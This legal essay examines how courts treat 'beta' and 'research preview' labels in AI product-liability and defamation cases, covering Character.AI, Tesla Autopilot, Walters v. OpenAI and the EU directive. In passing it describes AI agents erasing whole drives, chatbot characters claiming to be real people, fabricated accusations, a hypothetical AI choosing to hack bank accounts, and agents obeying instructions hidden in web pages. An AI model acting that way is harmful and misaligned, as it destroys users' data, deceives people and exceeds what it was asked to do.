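The American Law Institute dropped consumer expectations as a separate test for design defects in its 1998 Restatement, though for nearly the opposite reason. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the new Restatement treated the test as a source of excessive liability. Some states still use it. California lets victims choose either test, but its courts reserve consumer expectations for failures that people can judge from everyday experience. An agent's deletion of the wrong folder might qualify, but a subtle flaw in a model's training probably would not.

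### Warnings and safer designs

Most states now use some form of the risk-utility test. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Jurors can consider how likely and how serious the danger was, what the alternative would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's usefulness. They can also consider warnings and the expectations that marketing created. A preview label is therefore only one factor, and it matters mainly to the extent that it prevents injuries.

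The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) involved a much better warning than any preview label. Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tire exploded as he was fitting it on a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tire warned workers never to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim and included a picture of a man thrown into the air. Martinez also ignored instructions to use a safety cage and not to lean over the tire. He thought the sizes matched because he had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim. His employer had not given him a working tire-mounting machine.

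His family argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the bundle of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim. Competitors had adopted such a design by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after it made Martinez's tire. The family did not claim that the warning was inadequate. The jury held Goodrich entirely responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation. Goodrich appealed, arguing that a tire that was safe when used as the warning directed could not be defective.

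That had been the position of the 1965 Restatement, which let a seller assume that people would read and obey a warning. The Texas court rejected it and followed the new Restatement, under which warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". People may miss a warning, be distracted or not care enough to follow it. The dissenting justices thought that such a clear warning made the tire reasonably safe, and pointed out that few accidents had involved tires with this label. The majority agreed that this was relevant but left the jury to weigh it.

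One of the Restatement's examples is closer to the problem with AI agents. A worker loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the machinery, despite a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. A warning can't help someone who has no chance to act on it, and a user is in much the same position as the worker when an agent deletes a drive in a second or two.

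Under the Restatement, an adequate warning is normally enough if the maker can't reasonably remove the danger. Nobody has found a way to stop language models from inventing facts completely, so a company that clearly warns about this may have done all that the law requires. The victim would then have to identify something else the company could have changed. For example, Anthropic blocked its Chrome agent from financial sites, and a company that left such sites open would have to explain why.

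### A safeguard that costs fifty cents

Suppose a company releases a preview agent to a million people. It leaves out a safeguard that would cost $0.50 per user and would prevent a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the injury:

1/100,000 × $1,000,000 = $10 per user

Across all users, the company can expect ten injuries costing $10 million in total. It could prevent them with a $500,000 safeguard, so leaving the safeguard out is clearly unreasonable.

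Suppose the preview label makes users careful enough to cut the risk by a tenth. Nine injuries remain, and the expected loss is $9 per user, or 18 times the cost of the safeguard. The label would have to prevent 95% of the injuries to reduce the expected loss to $0.50, the cost of the safeguard. Even a tenth may be too high an estimate, given how little explicit warnings changed behaviour in the experiments on chatbots.

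The label could matter if the safeguard cost $9.50, because it would lower the expected loss from $10 to $9 and make omitting the safeguard reasonable. A safeguard may also have drawbacks that are harder to price. One that asks for confirmation at every step makes an agent slower, and waiting to build it delays a product that may help people. If these drawbacks brought the total cost to $12 per user, the company could reasonably omit the safeguard with or without a label. A company defending a preview will therefore usually do better to argue about the cost of the safeguard than about the label.

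Jurors rarely get such exact numbers, but courts have long reasoned this way about carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. An AI company that omits a cheap safeguard can't defend itself by showing that its competitors' previews also lack it.

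### A warning has to name the danger

Under the Restatement, a product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable danger. A preview label alone will almost never be an adequate warning, because it does not tell users what might happen or how to avoid it. A warning such as "This agent may delete files outside the folder you choose, so back up your drive first" does both. A company that gives this warning has a real defence to a failure-to-warn claim, whether or not it also labels the product a beta.

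The duty to warn can continue after release. Steenson explains that under the Restatement, a seller must warn existing customers about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This matters especially for previews, because companies release them partly to discover faults. A company that monitors how people use its agent will learn about dangers sooner than a tire company would, and it can easily contact its users. If it discovers a serious danger and doesn't warn them, the original preview label will be a weak defense.

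### Disclaimers and financial losses

Disclaimers are even weaker than warnings when a consumer is physically injured. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Disclaimers* (2016) explains that disclaimers do not affect strict liability claims under the 1965 Restatement, although courts have upheld clear ones between businesses. Section 18 of the 1998 Restatement similarly prevents sellers from using disclaimers, waivers or limits on remedies to defeat or reduce a valid claim for injury to a person. If a California court applied this rule to the Raine family's product claims, OpenAI could not defeat them with the clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk.

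Most American courts treat purely financial loss differently, under what is called the economic loss rule. If a preview forecasting tool leads a shop to order $5,000 too much stock, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, these courts would tell the shop's owner to rely on her contract.

There are two main reasons for it. A buyer and a seller can agree in advance on a product's quality and price, so a cheap beta with few promises may be a fair bargain. Financial losses also spread easily between businesses, and without some limit a single software fault could lead to claims from thousands of strangers.

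Because of the economic loss rule, preview labels protect companies more than the law on injuries suggests. When a wrong forecast or an unwanted purchase costs money but injures no one, the company's as-is clause and liability cap apply. Courts may treat deleted files the same way. People without a contract can be even worse off. Steenson cites a 1997 Minnesota ruling that let buyers of goods sue for economic losses but required other people to show physical injury, so a bystander who loses only money may have no claim, whatever the product's label.

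### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as a tangible good, or something else that is distributed and used in a similar way, and excludes services (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers could be a product or a service.

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, the company argued that its chatbot app was a service. The app, which opened as a public beta in 2022, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Until August 2024, its age rating was 12 and up. Sewell, who lived in Florida, began using it in April 2023, at 14, and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He became attached to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and exchanged messages with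 it moments before he killed himself in February 2024. "I feel like it's a big experiment," Garcia said, according to The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and they have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to filter out indecent content and designed its characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

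Character.AI also displayed a notice in its chats reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. Conway did not mention it in her ruling. At that stage she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, so she was not weighing the company's evidence. Garcia had alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, which would contradict the notice.

I doubt the notice would have helped the company much at trial. It warned users about false statements, but the danger in this case was that a lonely teenager would become dependent on a chatbot. A boy can know a character is fictional and still fall in love with it. A notice inside the app also would not have reached the teenager's mother, who said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

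Conway noted that Florida law gives companies a defence to failure-to-warn claims if the person did not read the product's warning or already knew about the risk. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown that she usually read warnings or used parental controls, but Conway found no authority requiring her to say so at that stage. A company could try the same defence against a user who knew that a product was in beta, but it would need to show that the user knew about the particular danger.

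Conway also let Garcia continue her claim against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. A company that supplies a preview model to an app developer could face a similar claim from the app's users. It could argue that it had told the developer not to use the preview in production, but the users would probably never have seen that instruction.

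The court decided only that Garcia had a case to argue, and other courts don't have to follow its ruling. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the corporate law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the ruling as part of a broader change in how courts see software. But the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

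No jury decided the matter. Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents injured people, lists the case as settled in 2026, and OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that Google settled too. By December 2024, Character.AI had already strengthened its notice to tell users "This is an AI and not a real person" and advise them to treat everything the chatbot said as fiction, according to Michigan Public (2024). The company also added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention hotline when self-harm comes up. The pop-up is probably more useful than the new wording because it changes the product's design and appears at the moment of danger.

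Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that other courts have since refused to protect chatbot companies under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. By June 2026, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone. Even where Section 230 doesn't apply, a court must still decide whether a chatbot is a product, and the victim must still prove a defect.

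### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An AI preview released before that date may still come under the new rules if it later receives a major update, because the law can treat the updated software as a new product.

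According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the law covers AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. It applies whether or not the company charges for the software, so a free research preview is covered if the company supplies it as part of its business. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, which could protect a university that publishes an experimental model.

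Information, however, is not a product under the directive, which raises a difficult question about chatbots, similar to the one in Garcia's case. If an agent deletes someone's photos, the software itself has caused the damage. But if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and the user takes it, the company may argue that information caused the harm, and the user can reply that the system malfunctioned when it produced the advice. The directive doesn't clearly settle this, so European courts will have to.

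A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, including its labelling, so a company can cite its preview label. But under the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The recitals also base the standard on what the public at large is entitled to expect. The word "entitled" helps with the circularity in the American consumer test, because people may be entitled to safety even after companies have taught them to expect less.

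The label might matter more if the company really limited the preview to trained testers, since courts consider the intended users. But the maker of a public chatbot has to plan for reasonably foreseeable use, including by careless users and children.

Two other rules could help companies that release early versions. A product isn't defective merely because a better version appears later, so an improved general release doesn't by itself prove that the preview was unsafe. And if the damage was partly the injured person's own fault, a court may reduce the compensation. American juries can do something similar, as one did when it assigned the driver a share of the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*. But an attacker's actions don't reduce the company's liability to the victim, for example when someone hides instructions in a web page and a defective agent follows them.

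The directive bans contracts that limit or exclude this liability to the injured person. National law can't cap it either. A $1,000 limit on claims about previews would therefore have no effect on a valid claim under the directive.

But many people harmed by a preview will have no such claim. The directive compensates only individuals, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination, though other laws may.

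The case of the Greek photographer who lost his drive to Google's Antigravity preview shows how narrow the directive's rule on data is. If the same thing happened with a new product in 2027, he could claim the cost of recovering his family pictures, unless he had a free way to restore them. The directive would not cover pictures he used in his work, even if he also kept them for private reasons. For those, he would have to rely on his contract or national law, where the preview terms might still matter.

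He would probably find a defect easier to prove than an American would. A court must presume a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, although the company can rebut this. The company could reply that malfunctions are normal in a preview, but that seems a poor answer when he asked the agent to clear one folder and it erased a whole drive. In more complicated cases, a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include its safety tests. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

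### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the directive, a company is not liable for a defect if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. This defence, which lawyers call the development risk defence, seems to suit experimental products. A company might argue that it called its model experimental because science could not yet reveal all the model's faults.

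The defence is much narrower, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the particular company knew. Microsoft may not have foreseen its Bing chatbot's long, strange conversations, but a tester could have found the problem by talking to it for two hours. Under the new directive, a fault like that would almost certainly count as discoverable. OpenAI would have had even less chance of using the defence for Operator's missing confirmations, because it had measured them before launch.

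A stronger case would be a failure that no existing test could have revealed. Even then, the company would have to address a recital under which a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The company may also lose the defence during a preview, because it keeps control of a model it can still update, and the directive takes account of knowledge that emerges while the company has that control. Once outside researchers publish a way to find the defect, the company would struggle to call it undiscoverable.

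Member states can also restrict the defence by keeping existing laws that hold makers liable for undiscoverable defects, or by introducing new ones for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies it. An AI company could therefore have the defence in one member state but not in another.

By itself, the label is weak evidence that the company knew about the danger. "Experimental" suggests that the company expected some faults, but not that it knew about the one that hurt the victim. Internal documents are usually much stronger evidence. In the Texas tire case, the family produced a 1976 B.F. Goodrich test request recording that a mismatched tire had broken "as anticipated". Garcia relied on warnings from Google employees that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. In holding that the defendants owed users a duty of care, Conway cited Garcia's allegations that they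 knew the risks.

A specific warning should make little difference to the European defence, even if a company worries that it will give victims the same kind of evidence. If the company knew about a fault well enough to describe it, the fault was discoverable and the defence was already lost. Leaving the fault out of the warning would not restore the defence, and it would leave users who might have avoided injury with no reason to be careful.

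## How juries divide fault between maker, user and victim

A preview label that fails as a defence can still reduce the damages a company pays. Jurors who decide that a defective product caused an injury usually have to consider who else was at fault. The company can then argue that the user knew the product was unfinished and relied on it anyway.

### Comparative fault

Under comparative fault, jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the court adjusts the damages to match. If a user loses $100,000 and jurors put 30% of the fault on her, she can recover $70,000. California and some other states apply this rule however large her share is. In most states, she recovers nothing if her share reaches 50% or, in some of them, only if it exceeds 50%. A few states, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault on her part can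 defeat a negligence claim.

The table shows what she could recover of her $100,000 under each rule.

| User's share of fault | No cut-off | Nothing at 50% or more | Nothing above 50% | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In a state with a cut-off, a small change in the jurors' opinion of the user can cost her a lot of money. Suppose they raise her share of the fault from 45% to 55% because of a preview label. She would lose $10,000 in California, but in a state with a cut-off she would lose the entire $55,000 she could have recovered at 45%.

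How much a label should raise the user's share of the fault depends on what she could learn from it. She is at fault if she failed to take reasonable care, so jurors have to decide what a careful person would have done differently. They can work that out from a warning that names the danger, but not from the word "beta". The company could also argue that she accepted the risk, which many states now treat as part of comparative fault, but that argument generally succeeds only if she knew about the particular danger.

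### Two verdicts for Tesla

The fullest record of jurors judging a product with a beta label comes from lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with its beta steering function, Autosteer.

Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb in Los Angeles in 2019 while Autopilot was on. She said the airbag broke her jaw and knocked out teeth. Tesla replied that she had used Autosteer on city streets, against the instructions in the owner's manual. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that they blamed a distracted driver and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, which is a much more specific warning than the word "beta".

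In the second case, *Molander v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs used the "beta" label against Tesla. In 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles an hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. The plaintiffs' lawyer told jurors that the system Lee had bought was still in beta, and that a car company should never sell experimental vehicles to consumers. He also showed them a 2017 internal Tesla analysis that discussed incorrect steering commands. Tesla answered that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

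Neither jury divided damages. Under California's rule, Hsu could have recovered something even if she had been 90% at fault, and Lee's passengers weren't driving. They all lost because the jurors did not hold Tesla liable. So besides reducing the damages a company owes, a driver's carelessness may convince jurors that nothing was wrong with the product.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up. The car was going about 62 miles an hour because he had his foot on the accelerator. It ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo,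 who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

McGee was easy to blame. Autopilot switched off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, and this had happened to him 23 times in three months. He had learned to get Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. He had already triggered one shutdown on the day of the crash. He admitted he had been responsible for driving safely.

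Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 2025). She explained that an injury can have several legal causes, and McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alarm.

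Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. The victims' experts said Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have monitored their attention better. One thought that suspending Autopilot for a week after each shutdown would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but Bloom noted that the company had since introduced such a suspension. She dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design.

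McGee's 23 shutdowns showed that he was careless, but also that Tesla had recorded his misuse and let him carry on. An AI company's logs of a user ignoring warnings in a preview could likewise be used against both the user and the company.

### What "beta" did in the case

The word "beta", Tesla's own label for the software, plays a small part in Bloom's 98-page order, and it was the victims who relied on it. Their expert Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction engineer, wrote that Tesla had let McGee take "a significant level of personal risk" by driving with beta software. Tesla wanted this opinion excluded, calling it a throwaway line meant to prejudice the jury.

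Bloom excluded the opinion. Moore had not explained why beta software is more dangerous than finished software, or what Tesla and other carmakers meant by "beta". When asked to support his view, he said it spoke for itself. He also wrote that beta testers generally have to accept whatever goes wrong, but he cited no evidence that Tesla required this of its drivers. Bloom's reasoning would make it hard for either side to rely on the word "beta" alone. A company that says its label warned users of a danger should also have to show what the label meant.

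The victims' other expert, Mary Cummings, had also discussed beta software in her report. Tesla had not challenged that part, so Bloom left her free to testify about it. But Cummings admitted she had no study showing that the "Autosteer Beta" message confused drivers.

The victims also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers that Autopilot was still in beta, but Bloom did not rule on that point separately. She found that the messages on the car's screen, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The label "beta" does not describe that risk either. The manual did, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida. Here the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla had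 made the warnings too hard to find.

Jurors may have heard about the "beta" label from Cummings, but their division of fault does not show whether it raised McGee's share, raised Tesla's or had no effect.

### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which roughly $59 million was for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share was therefore:

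$129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, more than 80% of the roughly $243 million Tesla owes. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them.

To get punitive damages in Florida, the victims had to show something close to a reckless disregard for human life. They pointed out that federal crash investigators had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which Tesla could have done but did not. They also accused Tesla of delaying repairs so that it could keep collecting data from its drivers. Bloom decided that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had acted recklessly "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit".

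That finding should worry any company that releases an unfinished product to learn from its users. Learning from customers isn't reckless in itself, and earlier in 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case. But the defence that a company was still improving its product is much weaker once it has been warned of a danger it could have removed.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, still arguing that McGee deserved all the blame. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla was then expected to appeal, so a higher court could still reduce or cancel the award.

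### Why it mattered that the victims were bystanders

Marquette's article describes *Benavides* as the first of these trials with a third-party victim. Lee's passengers were not driving, but they were inside the Tesla, whereas Benavides and Angulo had no connection to the car. The jury assigned Benavides and Angulo none of the fault.

If McGee had sued with the same 67% share of fault, he could have recovered a third of his losses under the Florida rule that applied in 2019, but nothing under the cut-off that Florida adopted in 2023. Tesla's best argument, that the driver had ignored its warnings, could not reduce the bystanders' recovery in the same way, because they had not ignored any warnings.

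Assigning fault to the driver, McGee, could reduce what the victims collected from Tesla. In some states, under a rule called joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any one of the responsible parties. Florida has mostly abolished that rule, so Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share, which came to about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum, and few drivers could pay anything near $86 million.

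A preview label could therefore cost a bystander money even though he never saw it. If jurors consider the user more careless because of the label, they may shift fault from the company to the user, who often can't pay. In *Benavides*, every ten percentage points of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee would have reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by $12.9 million. Joint and several liability would prevent the bystander's loss by making the company cover what the user can't pay.

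Being a bystander also limits which claims a victim can bring. Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because Benavides and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said. They could still sue over Tesla's warnings to McGee, because Florida courts let people sue when they are hurt as a result of a poor warning to someone else.

### When jurors blame the AI

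When a chatbot or agent is involved in a harm, jurors may also blame the AI system itself. The AI can't be a defendant or pay damages, so a court has to divide all the fault among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to the blame people would have put on the AI.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business records from a server they share. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. Then the researchers told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

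In the first round, 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had also contributed to the harm. About 37% of answers in the deleted-records case blamed the AI, compared with about 10% in a case where the AI had given safe advice.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they reassigned the AI's 15%, and what this would mean for a victim who had lost $100,000.

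| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Most the victim can recover in total | Company's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share of fault to the company. The second raised the remaining parties' shares proportionally. The third raised the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI's 15 percentage points, so the company's share was smaller than when the AI shared the blame.

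How common this problem is depends on how much of the AI's fault the company should take. If it should take all of it, then some of that fault moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If it is fair to scale up the remaining parties' shares in proportion, the figure drops to 27%. The second standard is easier to defend as a neutral baseline, because American courts commonly divide the share of a party who can't pay in that way. By that standard, the problem affected 26 of the 389 answers analysed, or about 7%, though it could matter a great deal to a victim near a cut-off.

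None of the four cases included a preview label, but one included a specific warning. In that case, an AI produces a diet plan and says that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. The victim knows he has such a condition but ignores the warning, adds a weekly fast that his friend suggested, and ends up in hospital. With the AI excluded from the division of fault, jurors assigned him an average of 64%, enough to bar him from recovering damages in most states.

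We can't attribute all of that 64% to the warning, because Nguyen and colleagues showed the case only with the warning, and the man also knew about his own illness. But jurors seem to hold ignored advice against a victim when it was specific. In the deleted-records case, one juror said they put half of the fault on the neighbour partly because he had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The researchers also explained the legal rules to the jurors, to see whether they would change their figures to help a victim avoid a cut-off. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off after jurors learned about a rule that had one, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without one. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% while repeating the same reasons. Real juries may do this more often, since an earlier study of actual verdicts found that juries in states with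 a cut-off were less likely to put most of the fault on the victim.

These mock jurors differed from a typical jury in that they all had university degrees, decided alone, and heard no lawyers argue about who was to blame. In a real trial, the company's lawyer would remind jurors about an ignored label, and the victim's lawyer would ask why the company had released the product so early.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

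Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the company that made the agent in the deleted-records case could not defend against a claim by arguing that the agent deleted the files on its own.

But AB 316 does not make the company automatically liable. The company can still dispute that its product caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame other people, for example by telling jurors that the user ignored a preview label. The law stops the company from blaming the AI, but jurors can still blame the user or the victim, as some of the mock jurors did.

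### When the company skipped its tests

People may blame a user less once they learn that the company was careless before launch. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, a user asks the AI only to make money, and the AI decides to hack. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

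A later experiment added the company that developed the AI to the story. In one version, the company had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. People then saw the company as a major cause of the theft. They rated the user as significantly less responsible than people had when the story did not mention the company, even though the new story made him look more careless by saying he had left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

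In the other version, the company had run the tests, learned that its AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. People judged the company about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results. The user in this version had told the AI to hack the accounts. People blamed him more than the company, but they thought the company was better able to foresee the harm.

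People rated each party separately rather than dividing fault by percentage as jurors do, so blaming the company did not force them to blame the user less. The lower ratings for the user are therefore more interesting, although the comparison is between groups recruited for different experiments. Carro and Lagnado did not test a label or a warning. If real jurors react similarly, a company takes a considerable risk by blaming a user for trusting a preview when its own records show that it skipped a test.

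## False statements by chatbots that carry a warning

A warning can protect a company more when its chatbot accuses a real person of an invented crime than it would after a physical injury. If an agent wipes a drive, the files are gone even if the user read a warning first, but a false accusation damages a reputation only if somebody believes it. A warning that stops the reader from believing the accusation prevents the harm, and may mean that the company has committed no legal wrong.

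A warning can therefore defeat a claim by someone who never saw it. That would be unfair to a pedestrian hit by a car, but it makes sense when a chatbot falsely accuses someone, because a warning that keeps readers from believing the accusation also protects the accused. However, general warnings often didn't work in the experiments on users' behaviour.

In American law, a defamation plaintiff generally must show that the defendant was at fault in communicating to someone else a false statement of fact that harmed the plaintiff's reputation. Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, while public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A warning can help the company argue that readers would not take the chatbot's output as a statement of fact, and it is also evidence that the company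 took care.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. The think tank AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes what he did. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the full complaint, and it replied that it could not access the internet. After he tried the link twice more, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzling its money.

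Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings about this. When he asked for news reports on the case, ChatGPT replied that its information ended in September 2021, before the foundation had sued. He also sat on the foundation's board. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three independent grounds.

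Cason first held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as "actual facts" without checking, given the warnings and his experience with ChatGPT. She also found that Riehl himself had not believed it.

The second was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew the chatbot would invent things. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to show actual malice, but nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

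The third was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

ChatGPT still carried its "research preview" label at the time, but Riehl's most useful warnings came from its replies during the conversation, which showed that it had not read the document it was summarising and had no information about the period in question. Few users get such clear signs that a specific answer is unreliable.

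### How much depended on one reader

The reader's response to the chatbot's output gave Walters very little support for his claim. Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the ruling comes from a single trial court and leaves harder cases open, such as those in which a reader believes or repeats the output, many people receive it, or the victim complains to the company first or loses money.

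Cason's reasoning could be read more broadly, to mean that OpenAI's disclaimers are enough by themselves. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that lawsuits of this kind would then be pointless. A company could avoid liability for any accusation its chatbot made by putting a one-line disclaimer under the chat box. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2023 that a general disclaimer should not have this effect, since repeating a rumour can be defamatory even if the speaker admits it may be untrue.

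The broader reading has some merit. Readers expect a newspaper to have checked an accusation before printing it, but chatbot users in 2023 had no good reason to expect the same. This defence gets weaker as chatbots improve, though. A July 2026 commentary on the media law blog Inforrm suggests that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to argue that a reasonable user would not take its answers as fact.

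AEI welcomes the ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors. It also expects responsibility to move to journalists. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters would have had a much better case against AmmoLand, and the warnings Riehl had seen would have been evidence of his carelessness. This shifts responsibility from the company to the user, which seems fair for an editor, who checks facts for a living, but less fair for a homeowner who asks about a local builder and mentions the answer to a neighbour.

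### When readers believe the chatbot

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says that its customers believed false statements they read about it. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had cancelled after reading on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River.

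Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. If its account is right, readers acted on the statement and the company lost business, so it avoids two of the problems that defeated Walters. It may also have to prove only negligence, if the court doesn't treat it as a public figure. Google moved the case to federal court, and in October 2025 Lambert reported that Wolf River's request to return it to state court was still pending.

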